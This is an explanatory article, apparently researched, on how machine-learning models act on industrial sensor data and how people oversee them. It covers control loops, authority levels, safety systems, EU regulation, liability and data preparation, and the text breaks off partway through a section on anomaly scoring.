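# Machine-learning systems that act on industrial sensor data: how they decide, and how people oversee them

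## How sensor data becomes a decision in a plant

Factories, chemical plants, water utilities and data centres depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows, controllers compare the measurements with targets, and motors, pumps and valves make the physical adjustments. For decades engineers have written the rules that determine how the equipment responds to the measurements. A machine-learning model instead learns its behaviour from patterns in past data. Many of the models now in plants only monitor data and issue warnings, but some change the plant's settings themselves. In 2018 Google gave a learned system direct control of cooling in several data centres. Until then, data-centre managers had decided whether to carry out the system's recommendations, according to MIT Technology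 Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in unusual detail. The researchers, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane, ran it on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. A cooling plant has few kinds of machine and an obvious purpose, so it is a good example for following a single measurement from start to finish.

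### One reading, from sensor to valve

The plant cools water for air conditioning. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, remove heat from the water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Pumps send the cold water round the building. Suppose a sensor at a chiller's outlet measures the water at 45°F (about 7°C).

The sensor turns the temperature into a signal and sends it to a controller inside the chiller. The controller stores a target temperature, called the setpoint, and adjusts the compressor to close any gap between the target and the measurement. The compressor motor is an actuator, the engineering term for any device that moves something physical on a controller's command. This cycle repeats every few seconds or faster, without involving a person or a learned model.

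In a refinery, the same reading would also go up to a distributed control system (DCS), the plant-wide system that runs the controllers and lets operators see and change settings. In a building, a building management system does that job. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a control centre that collects readings from its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. A data historian, a database of time-stamped measurements, keeps the readings so that engineers can look at trends and train models.

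Luo and colleagues recorded the state of the plant every five minutes and gave the model 50 of the 176 available measurements. The model had about a minute to return twelve settings, including a water temperature for each of three chillers, a flow for the condenser-water pumps (which serve the cooling towers), and the number of towers and pumps to run. The building management system ran its own safety checks on these settings, could change them, and sent the result to the equipment.

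The chiller's controller now has a new temperature to hold. Other controllers open and close the valves that let chilled water into the building's air-handling units, and those valves need to open less if the water arrives colder. A sensor reading can therefore change a valve's position even though the model never sent that valve a command. A change in water flow has its full effect in about five minutes. Switching a chiller on or off commits the plant for two hours, because the operators' rules forbid more frequent switching. The researchers left decisions about switching to hand-written rules.

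### Feedback, PID and model predictive control

The chiller's controller works by feedback: it measures the result of its last adjustment and uses the remaining error to make the next one. In nearly every plant the standard feedback controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If *e* is the error, the output is

output = Kp × *e* + Ki × (*e* added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of *e*)

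Suppose the setpoint is 44°F and the water is at 46°F. The proportional term makes a correction in proportion to the current two-degree error. Used alone, it usually leaves the water a little short of the target, because the correction shrinks to zero as the error does. The integral term grows as long as any error remains, which removes the shortfall. The derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing and reduces overshoot. Engineers choose a constant for each term, which is called tuning, and a badly tuned loop is sluggish or swings back and forth.

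PID controllers are popular because they are simple, easy to interpret and backed by established tuning methods (*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, 2024). However, a single loop corrects one measurement after it has moved off target, and its formula doesn't account for limits elsewhere in the plant.

A model predictive control (MPC) controller contains an explicit mathematical model of the process. At each step, it uses the current readings to predict how the plant would respond to various sequences of moves over the coming period. It then chooses the sequence that best meets its objective while satisfying every constraint, meaning the limits on actions and future readings. It carries out only the first move, then discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again from fresh measurements at the next step. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box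 Models* (2019) describes this process for a small combined energy plant, with a rule-based controller as a backup in case the optimisation fails.

MPC can perform much better than separate PID loops holding fixed targets. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) compared the two in a simulated distillation column. MPC did better in all five scenarios at the column's normal operating point, with an aggregate score of 0.122 against 0.836, where lower is better. However, MPC needs a process model that somebody has to build and keep matched to the equipment. Luo and colleagues cite the effort of doing this for every building as a reason to try learning instead. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that the optimisation becomes hard to solve when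 the process is strongly nonlinear or involves on-off choices.

Conventional control consists of PID, MPC and fixed logic (if the tank is full, close the inlet), none of which uses a learned policy. Any learned system has to do better than these, and the fair comparison is often with a well-tuned MPC controller rather than a bare PID loop.

### Moving a setpoint and moving a valve

Controllers are often layered. In cascade control, a slow outer loop computes the setpoint for a fast inner loop, which moves the equipment. The inner loop must be clearly faster, or the outer loop will change the setpoint before the inner loop has settled. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) puts this difference in response time at a factor of five or more.

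A learned model usually serves as the outer control loop, which sets targets for an inner loop. If the model sets a chilled-water target of 43°F, a PID loop that engineers understand and have tested makes the second-by-second adjustments to reach and hold that temperature. If the model stops responding, the inner loop keeps holding the last target. A model that sets valve positions directly has no inner loop beneath it, so it has to respond to every disturbance itself. If its output is late or missing, the valve stays where it was while process conditions change.

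Plants have mostly taken the more cautious approach. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) observes that plants do not in practice replace their base layer of PID controllers with neural networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the two cooling trials, where the learned system recommended setpoints for the existing controllers to track and gave control back to the existing rules when it had no safe action to offer. However, the existing controllers track a bad setpoint as closely as a good one, so having the learned system adjust only setpoints protects against jerky or missing commands but does very little against wrong ones.

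### The layers of a plant and where models sit

Engineers commonly draw this stack as the Purdue model, a reference scheme that researchers at Purdue University developed with industry in the 1990s. Level 0 is the physical equipment and Level 5 is the corporate network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partner agencies, matches each level with uses of AI. The paces in the table are typical and overlap.

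| Purdue level | What sits there | Usual pace | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Continuous | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, PID loops | Milliseconds to seconds | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | DCS, operator screens | Seconds to minutes | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
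| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, production management | Minutes to days | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and office systems | Hours to months | Workflow tools, language models, analysis of exported data |

In every use CISA lists at Levels 2 and 3, the model's output goes to a person. A model that writes setpoints into the control system goes further, and it may run outside these levels altogether. DeepMind (2018) describes Google's cloud-based data-centre system, which took in a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes and sent actions back to the site.

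The industrial internet of things, the practice of networking sensors and machines and connecting them to the internet, made that possible. Older plant control systems already had sensors and computers, but the signals mostly stayed on site, in specialised, single-purpose equipment. Cheap networked instruments give a model many more measurements. Shared data platforms put those measurements in one place, and remote computing lets a company train and run models too large for a plant controller. NIST also describes edge computing, where some of the processing stays close to the machines to avoid the delay of sending data to a remote computer and waiting for the result.

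In *Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2020) count four sources of delay: collecting the data, sending it, computing a prediction and getting a response from the controls. They drew on systems that their company, Petuum, had installed at two cement plants. Five-minute decisions about water temperature can tolerate the combined delay, but a pressure loop that must react in a fraction of a second cannot. Connecting a model to the plant also makes the plant less isolated, because an intruder can try to use the same network path that lets the model write to it.

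### The safety instrumented system

Many processes can injure people if control fails, so plants equip them with a safety instrumented system, which has separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state whatever the ordinary controls do. The system does not optimise the process. On a chemical reactor, for example, it might close the feed valve once the temperature passes a fixed threshold.

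Plants keep the shutdown logic separate so that a single fault does not remove both control and protection. If the learned model, the DCS and the shutdown logic all relied on one thermometer and it stuck at a normal reading, the reactor could overheat with nothing to stop it. The same reasoning applies to software and networks, so a model that can write to the DCS should have no way to change or disable the shutdown logic. According to NIST, designers historically gave safety systems no connection to the rest of the controls. Some modern products let the two communicate or combine them in one device, but their safety functions must still meet the same international standard, IEC 61511.

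A safety instrumented system covers only hazards that engineers identified beforehand, and a shutdown is expensive, so the system is a poor substitute for limits on the model itself. Those limits include the safety filter, a separate check that passes, alters or blocks an action before it reaches the equipment. According to NIST, safety instrumented systems are usually used in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. Office cooling is less hazardous, which is a reason to be careful about applying results from a chiller plant to a reactor.

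### What a model does, and how far it may go alone

Industrial AI covers four tasks with different requirements. Detecting means recognising that current readings fit a pattern, for instance that a chiller's thermometer no longer matches the one in the shared pipe. Predicting means estimating a future value, such as energy use over the next fifteen minutes. Recommending means proposing a change, which requires a prediction, a definition of "better" and a list of constraints. Acting means putting the change into effect.

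A model can forecast a plant's electricity use and still be no help in deciding what to change. Luo and colleagues first trained a model on historical data from the old rule-based controller, which had kept many settings constant. The resulting model often predicted well without using the settings at all.

A model that recommends or takes actions follows a policy, a rule that maps the current readings to an action. Engineers can write a policy by hand, as they did for the rule-based controller in the cooling trials. Bloor and colleagues distinguish a policy from a fixed sequence of moves. In their toy example, increasing the coolant flow takes a reactor from medium to low temperature nine times in ten, and otherwise the temperature doesn't change. A policy would then choose the next action based on the reactor's current temperature, while a fixed sequence would continue as if the temperature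 had dropped.

Reinforcement learning means training a policy from the rewards that follow its actions, in a simulator, in logged data or on the plant itself. In the cooling trials, the reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step, so using less energy earned a higher reward. It is not always clear which systems count as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* declines to count Google's data-centre system without a public primary source, while Luo and colleagues, several of them at Google, call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one used there. For someone supervising the system, what it can change without approval matters more than whether it is called reinforcement learning.

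That permission is its authority level. Four levels cover the systems in use:

| Authority level | What the model does | Who changes the plant | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Detects or predicts, and raises a warning | A person, who also works out what to do | Maintenance forecast from historian data |
| Advise | Recommends a specific change | A person, who carries it out or rejects it | Google's data-centre cooling before 2018 |
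| Act within limits | Changes settings inside bounds that people have set | The model, while operators watch and can switch it off | Google's data-centre cooling from 2018 |
| Act and retrain | Does the same, and updates itself from new plant data | The model, whose behaviour can differ from one day to the next | The two commercial cooling trials |

"Advise" is also called advisory mode. The two levels below it in the table are closed loop, meaning that the model's output changes the plant without a person approving each change. Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly for any feedback control, including a PID controller with no learned model. One product can span several levels. The cement system that Zou and colleagues describe suggests setpoints by default, can optionally send them straight to the controls, and switches to fixed logic whenever the incoming data fall outside set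 bounds.

A model's authority to control a plant can also be conditional. In the cooling trials, the rule-based controller ran the plant until an operator flipped a switch to give the model control. The model was disabled automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no valid action, and either the developers or Trane could turn it off by hand. The rule-based controller then took over as the fallback controller, the conventional control that runs the plant when the model is stopped or rejected.

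The difficulty in overseeing the cooling model is knowing when to use the switch. Every five minutes the model used 50 readings to score up to 100,000 combinations of twelve settings, and the version in use was at most a day old. An operator can check that each setting is within its permitted range but can't redo that comparison by hand, and some of the winning combinations were ones the written rules did not produce. The model often ran the cooling towers harder than the rules did, which used more power there but saved more in the chillers. It also set a chiller to 47°F when the supply water had a limit of 45°F. The chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the sensor that governed the limit, so the water was at exactly 45°F by the governing sensor, although the setting would look like a mistake to an operator. If the governing sensor had been the faulty one, the same setting would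 have sent out water two degrees too warm, and the operator would have seen the same numbers, with the limit apparently met.

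## Deciding how much authority to give the model

The operators in the cooling trials had a switch but little basis for deciding when to use it. A plant owner can ease that problem by deciding in advance which settings a model may change, by how much and with whose approval. Owners grant authority separately for each decision, which is why the cooling model could set water temperatures but not switch chillers. For some decisions, the model should have no authority and the plant should keep its conventional control.

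### Five tests, in order

In most cases, five questions are enough to decide how much authority to give the model: whether conventional control is already adequate, how severe the harm from a wrong action could be, how fast that harm would develop, whether anyone could reverse the action, and whether there is a working fallback controller. The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

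CISA advises owners to check whether an established capability, such as conventional control, meets their needs before pursuing a more complex AI system. NSA (2025), the US intelligence agency that co-wrote that guidance, tells owners to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The comparison should include improvements to existing controls, since retuning PID loops or adding MPC may be cheaper.

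It also helps to set the required benefit beforehand. In a fictional example from CISA, a company considering a model that predicts generator failures wants 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. That model only gives advice. The owner of a model that acts would need further thresholds, such as how often the model may break a limit and how often operators may have to take over before the trial ends.

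Severity depends on the worst action the model could take within its permitted range, including when a sensor is wrong. A trial is a cheap way to learn if the worst result is a larger electricity bill, but if the result could be an injury or a toxic release, the owner needs protection that doesn't depend on the model. A good record over several months can't replace that protection, because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary operation. Owners can reduce the severity by narrowing the permitted range. For example, permission to change a water temperature by two degrees gives the model much less authority than permission to choose any temperature the chiller can reach.

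Speed determines whether people can supervise the action at all. They can do so only if

time until harm > time to notice + time to decide + time for the plant to respond

Suppose a bad setpoint would overheat a room in 40 minutes. An alarm sounds after ten minutes, the operator takes ten more to find the cause, and the cooling takes five to respond, which leaves 15 minutes to spare. If the harm would occur in 90 seconds, the operator couldn't act in time, so only automatic protection counts as a safeguard. CISA similarly warns that when models directly influence control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

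A command is easier to reverse than its effect. An operator can restore an old temperature setpoint in a second, and the water returns to that temperature within minutes. In the cooling trials, switching a chiller committed the plant to that choice for two hours. Once a chemical has mixed with a reactor's contents, nobody can take it back out.

The fallback controller has to work from any state the model might leave the plant in. A model may save energy by running equipment closer to its limits than the old controller did, so a handover could start from conditions in which nobody has tested the old controller. If the fallback is a person with a manual valve, that person has to be present and have recent practice using it. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI control, so that nobody has to invent them during a fault.

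A decision that passes every test is a candidate for closed-loop control within limits. When the harm would be serious and hard to reverse, the model should usually have no more than an advisory role. If the process moves too fast for a person to approve a change, advisory mode doesn't help, and the decision generally belongs with conventional control. Retraining needs separate approval because the owner answered the five questions for one version of the model, and a retrained version may behave differently. For the same reason, the limits must sit outside the model, where retraining can't alter them.

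### A cooling setpoint, a feed rate and a shutdown

The same five questions lead to three different answers for a chilled-water temperature, the rate at which a chemical enters a heat-releasing reactor, and an emergency shutdown.

| Test | Cooling setpoint, office building | Reactor feed rate | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does conventional control suffice? | It works, but a model may save energy | Often, especially with MPC | Yes, fixed logic with a threshold |
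| Worst result | Discomfort, wasted energy, equipment wear | Fire, explosion or toxic release | Deaths if it fails to act, lost production if it acts needlessly |
| Speed of harm | Tens of minutes | Minutes, sometimes after a hidden delay | Seconds to minutes |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, within minutes | Partly, since the material is already inside | A missed shutdown, no |
| Fallback | Rule-based controller | Existing feed controller and a separate shutdown system | Very little, since the shutdown is itself the last resort |
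| Reasonable authority | Act within limits | Advise, and later perhaps act in a narrow band | Alert only |

How much authority a cooling model should have depends on the building. A setpoint error that only makes an office uncomfortably warm could damage servers in a data centre or interrupt surgery in a hospital. An owner who copies an authority level from one site to another has to repeat the severity test, even if the chillers are identical.

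The feed rate is harder because the model can make a dangerous mistake with no visible sign at the time. As the reactor gets hotter, the reaction releases heat at a rate that climbs roughly exponentially, while the cooling jacket removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant. Beyond some temperature the jacket can't keep up. If the model feeds too quickly while the mixture is cool, unreacted material accumulates while the temperature reading stays normal. The mixture may then warm up and react all at once, and closing the feed valve does not remove the material already in the reactor. An operator who approved each feed change by looking at the temperature would approve the dangerous ones too. A useful check would estimate how much unreacted material is in the reactor and compare the heat it could release with the cooling available.

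A learned model offers little advantage over a fixed threshold for emergency shutdown. Real emergencies are rare, so there is little training data, and the system must work the first time one occurs. A model can still help by warning earlier. An owner might also let it request a shutdown before the fixed threshold is reached, as long as it can't delay or cancel one. However, unnecessary shutdowns are costly too. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at the equipment supplier Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that one mistake in stopping or restarting an offshore field can lose up to a week of production.

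### The agencies' guidance of December 2025

CISA wrote its guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance's four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether it suits OT, to establish governance and testing, and to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies state that it does not override any existing legal duty.

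The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop (a person who takes part in the decision), citing safety and slow response times. This still allows some closed-loop control, and the more detailed advice does not require a person to approve every action. When AI is updating the control logic, the agencies suggest involving a person based on safety thresholds, a second sensor or changes in the plant's state. For example, a cooling model could adjust temperatures on its own within a two-degree band but stop for approval when two thermometers disagree.

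The agencies are firmer about language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models can produce plausible but false statements, and the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies cite no measured failure rates in plants, so this conclusion is expert judgement. It still seems reasonable for shutdowns, where fixed logic already works and the same readings must always produce the same answer.

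The agencies recommend that plants push data out to an AI system without giving it lasting access back into the OT network. This works well for an advisory model, since a person can read its output and make the change, but a closed-loop model in the cloud needs a route back in to write setpoints. The owner can run the model on site instead, or pass its setpoints through an intermediary that accepts only a short list of permitted commands.

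### When approval by a person adds little

The argument for closed-loop control is strongest when human approval has become a formality. The cooling model worked on a five-minute cycle, so an operator would have had to approve 288 decisions a day without being able to redo the model's comparisons. Requiring approval would have delayed the savings and caught only obvious errors, which a range check catches more reliably.

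The need to coordinate valves is another reason to give the model more authority. Moving one valve can disturb the temperature or level that another controls, so correcting them one at a time may make the plant oscillate. Experienced operators can manage two or three such interactions but struggle with more. On a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant of ENEOS Materials, a learned policy took over from operators who had been adjusting valves by hand because conventional control was inadequate.

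The slowness of people is a weaker argument for giving a model authority than it first appears, because a process too fast for a person to run is also too fast for a person to rescue from a bad model. A learned model is most useful where the interactions are too complicated for PID, MPC or an operator but the process is slow enough for someone to step in, as with chilled water. Giving a model authority over a fast pressure loop means relying entirely on automatic limits.

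For slow and complicated cases, it makes more sense for people to approve the model's limits than its individual changes to the settings. Operators and engineers can understand and debate a permitted temperature range, a maximum rate of change or the conditions for handing back control, but they can't usefully debate every combination of settings the model picks.

### How far industry has gone

Most recent evidence on adoption comes from companies that sell the technology, and most of it describes models that advise. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes an assistant that Honeywell built on its distributed control system and released in April 2026. The assistant uses language models to analyse site data and warn operators of developing problems, and the operators decide what to do. In pilots at the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies,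 its predictions came an average of five to ten minutes before the alarm would have sounded. That figure is Honeywell's own, reported without a rate of false or missed warnings. If it is accurate, operators would notice trouble sooner, which would help with the speed test without giving the model any authority to act.

The Yggdrasil project, which the oil company Aker BP is building more than 150 kilometres off Norway, is more ambitious. Aker BP plans to start production in 2027 from three platforms, two of them normally unmanned, and to run them from a control room on shore. Koch writes in POWER that the eventual aim is to start the plant with one button. His company, Siemens Energy, supplies the project's control systems and is preparing AI with Aker BP that would provide alerts, ranked lists of actions and shift plans, while operators keep final authority. Koch calls fully autonomous operation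 a long-term vision. His caution is more believable than a claim of success would be, because Siemens Energy has good reason to emphasise progress.

The IT supplier Advania surveyed how companies in Finland run their OT networks and found that AI has very little independent role in managing them. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, told the technology site ETN that he knew of no Finnish OT environment where AI changes the network without human approval. The survey concerns the networks that connect industrial equipment rather than control of the process itself, and ETN's article doesn't give the sample size.

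Lindfors' conditions for giving AI more authority would suit process control as well. In many critical environments, a second specialist already checks a change before anyone makes it, and he wants AI to face an equivalent check. He also wants the AI to present a plan for undoing a change before making it. Companies would start with tasks where they can contain the consequences, and widen the limits as the system proves reliable.

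Google's data centres, the two commercial cooling plants and the ENEOS column have nevertheless all used closed-loop control. None of these accounts includes an industry-wide count of plants, so we can't tell from them what share of models have authority to act. They are consistent with a pattern in which models usually give advice and closed-loop control is limited to well-understood equipment.

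### What the EU AI Act requires

The agencies' advice is optional, but some European rules are binding. The main duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In a plant, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is usually the owner. An owner that builds a model for its own use can be both.

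Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor can't avoid the rules just by calling a product an optimiser.

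An energy-saving model for office cooling would normally fall outside the definition, but a model that sets pressure in a town's gas network could fall inside it, even if the owner bought it to save energy. A model that controls cooling in a data centre that counts as critical digital infrastructure is an arguable case. The general definition covers damage to property, which includes overheated servers, but the clause that brings optimisers back in mentions only health and safety.

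The EU AI Act's risk classes are not a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is. Ordinary chemical production isn't on the Act's Annex III list, so a dangerous model that sets a reactor's feed rate may not be classed as high-risk, while a model in a district heating network is. The feed-rate model could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment. Laws on industrial accidents and workplace safety apply either way.

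The Omnibus also postponed the main duties. They had been due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and deadline for equivalent machinery rules |

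Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed and don't depend on technical standards being ready. A high-risk system already in service before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives owners a reason to install systems early, and it is unclear how it would apply to an older model that keeps retraining itself.

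Once the duties apply, Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, so closed-loop control remains lawful. For a plant, a safe stop normally means the fallback controller takes over, since stopping the model with no replacement could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

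Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. To be useful after an accident, a log would need to include the readings the model received, the version that was running, the action the model proposed and any change a safety check made to that action.

Article 26 sets out the owner's duties. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* includes the rest of this requirement, that these people also have training, authority and support. An operator who needs a manager's permission to switch the model off arguably lacks that authority. Deployers must also ensure that input data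 under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative, so sensor maintenance is part of a plant owner's compliance. The Omnibus left Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged.

### Machinery with learned safety functions

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is the European Union's law on machinery such as robots, presses and packaging lines. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories need assessment by an outside body. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A camera system that stops a robot when it recognises a person could fall into this category. A model that adjusts the robot's speed to save electricity would not, because it performs no safety function.

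Experts disagree about what "self-evolving" means. In its ordinary sense, the term suggests a system that keeps learning in use. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance company, argues that it also covers a model whose training ended before sale, because training produced behaviour that nobody programmed and that appears only in operation. On that reading, most machine-learning safety components would need an outside assessment. The argument fits the concern about unpredictable behaviour, but it stretches the word "evolving" and is only one company's interpretation. A manufacturer whose model stops learning before sale should settle the question with an assessment body before finishing the design.

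The regulation also bars self-evolving control systems from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, twice the minimum in the AI Act.

Before the Omnibus, a machine with a high-risk AI safety component had to meet the technical requirements of both the AI Act and EU machinery law. Laura Caroli reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) that the European Parliament wanted to take machinery, medical devices, toys and other regulated products out of the AI Act, arguing that they were already heavily regulated and that the Act would duplicate existing rules. The dispute nearly prevented an agreement.

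In the final text, the European Union moved only the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

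The Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements for the system itself, including human oversight and logging, and the manufacturer's duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The transfer list omits Article 26, which requires the owner to assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system. The new rules will therefore require manufacturers to make oversight possible, but need not require owners to assign people to do it. Employers still have general duties under workplace safety law, which may cover part of the gap.

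In the meantime, manufacturers have no dedicated standards for AI in machinery, but the Omnibus lets them rely on standards written for the AI Act where those exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to do the risk assessment anyway to avoid liability, taking into account current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

### Who answers for a bad action

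Suppose a model raises a reactor's feed rate, the reactor overheats and a worker is injured. The vendor trained the model, an integrator connected it to the controls, and the owner was running the plant. None of them can defend themselves by blaming the AI. CISA says humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, the part of plant safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly.

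If the model counts as high-risk, the AI Act assigns duties according to what each company did. The vendor, as the provider, is responsible for the design, documentation and instructions. The owner must use the system as instructed, assign people to oversee it and maintain the data the owner controls. An integrator or owner takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An owner could unknowingly take on these duties by using an energy optimiser to keep a gas network within its safe pressure.

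The European Union tightened the rules for that situation in the Omnibus. The original vendor must give the new provider technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An owner who overlooks that line in the contract could take on all the provider's duties without a right to the documents needed to fulfil them.

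Machinery law has a comparable rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the Machinery Regulation now defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. An integrator who adds a learned safety function to an existing press should therefore expect to be responsible for assessing the risk of that change as well as for the wiring.

Who pays the injured worker is a separate question that depends on national law, contracts and the EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853. The directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.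 The directive doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the owner would have to rely on contracts, insurance or national law to recover the cost of a ruined reactor.

Responsibility therefore depends heavily on what caused the accident. If the owner ignored a faulty thermometer, much of the responsibility may fall on the owner. A model that behaved differently from its documentation suggests the vendor is responsible, and an integrator who let commands bypass a safety filter would have a weak defence. If several causes combined, the companies may share the blame or spend years arguing about it.

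Contracts can settle some of this beforehand. CISA recommends that owners require suppliers to disclose AI features, let the operator disable them, and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It also advises logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. If the model and the operators change setpoints through the same account, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them raised the feed rate.

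## Recognising a pattern in streaming sensor data

Whether a model only raises alerts or moves a valve itself, it first has to recognise that the readings have changed in a way that matters. For example, a pump bearing might normally run at 50°C. As the bearing wears, friction warms it by a degree or so, which is hard to see because the reading already varies by about half a degree from minute to minute. The plant probably has an alarm at a fixed limit, say 53°C, but the bearing may be badly worn before it gets that hot. The model has to detect the change earlier without raising an alarm at every fluctuation.

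### Preparing the readings

Sensors rarely produce readings at the same times. The bearing temperature might arrive every ten seconds, the pump's flow every minute, and a laboratory analysis of the fluid twice a day. Engineers first align these readings to a common timeline, such as one row per minute. A row can hold the latest value or the minute's average. Averaging reduces noise but can erase a two-second pressure spike.

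The sensors' clocks may disagree too. If a pressure sensor's clock runs two seconds behind the valve's, the record can show the pressure rising before the valve closed, and a model may learn that the effect is the cause. *Industrial Analytics* (Diab, Harper and colleagues, 2017), a white paper from an industry consortium, calls this ordering problem common and suggests doing some of the analysis close to the sensors, before data from many sources are mixed.

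Data that arrive late can make a model perform better in testing than in service. A laboratory may take a sample at 9:00 and report the result at 11:00. If engineers file the result under 9:00 in the training data, the model learns to use information it won't have when it runs live. Storing both the time of measurement and the time of arrival prevents this. Physical delays also need correcting. In the cooling plants described earlier, a change in water flow took about five minutes to have its full effect, so a model that uses flow and temperature from the same minute pairs the wrong values.

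Engineers can fill a short gap by repeating the last known value, as long as they mark it as old. Without that mark, a lost network connection produces a flat line that looks just like a stuck sensor or a very steady process. Drawing a straight line across the gap works for historical data but not for live data, because the next reading hasn't arrived yet. Gaps are easy to find, and Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, left missing readings out of their overall scores because a simple check finds every one.

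Comparing sensors with each other catches errors that a range check misses. If two thermometers disagree, something is wrong, but engineers can't tell which one to believe. With a third, they can take the middle value. Engineers can also check readings against a physical relation. If flow meters show 100 cubic metres an hour entering a full pipe and 80 leaving it, either the pipe is leaking or a meter is wrong. A constant gap between sensors, like the two degrees between the chiller's sensor and the sensor that governed the limit, may only need a correction. A growing gap suggests that a sensor is failing or that a real fault is affecting only one sensor's readings.

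### Windows, features and scores

A single row rarely shows a pattern, so most detectors work on a window, meaning a run of consecutive readings. Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt (2026), in *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, use a procedure simple enough to follow by hand. They make each window as long as the signal's own main cycle and move it forward by half its length at a time. For each window they compute ten features, including the standard deviation, the average change between neighbouring readings and the number of times the signal crosses zero. Each feature then gets a score:

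score = |feature − its median| ÷ its median absolute deviation

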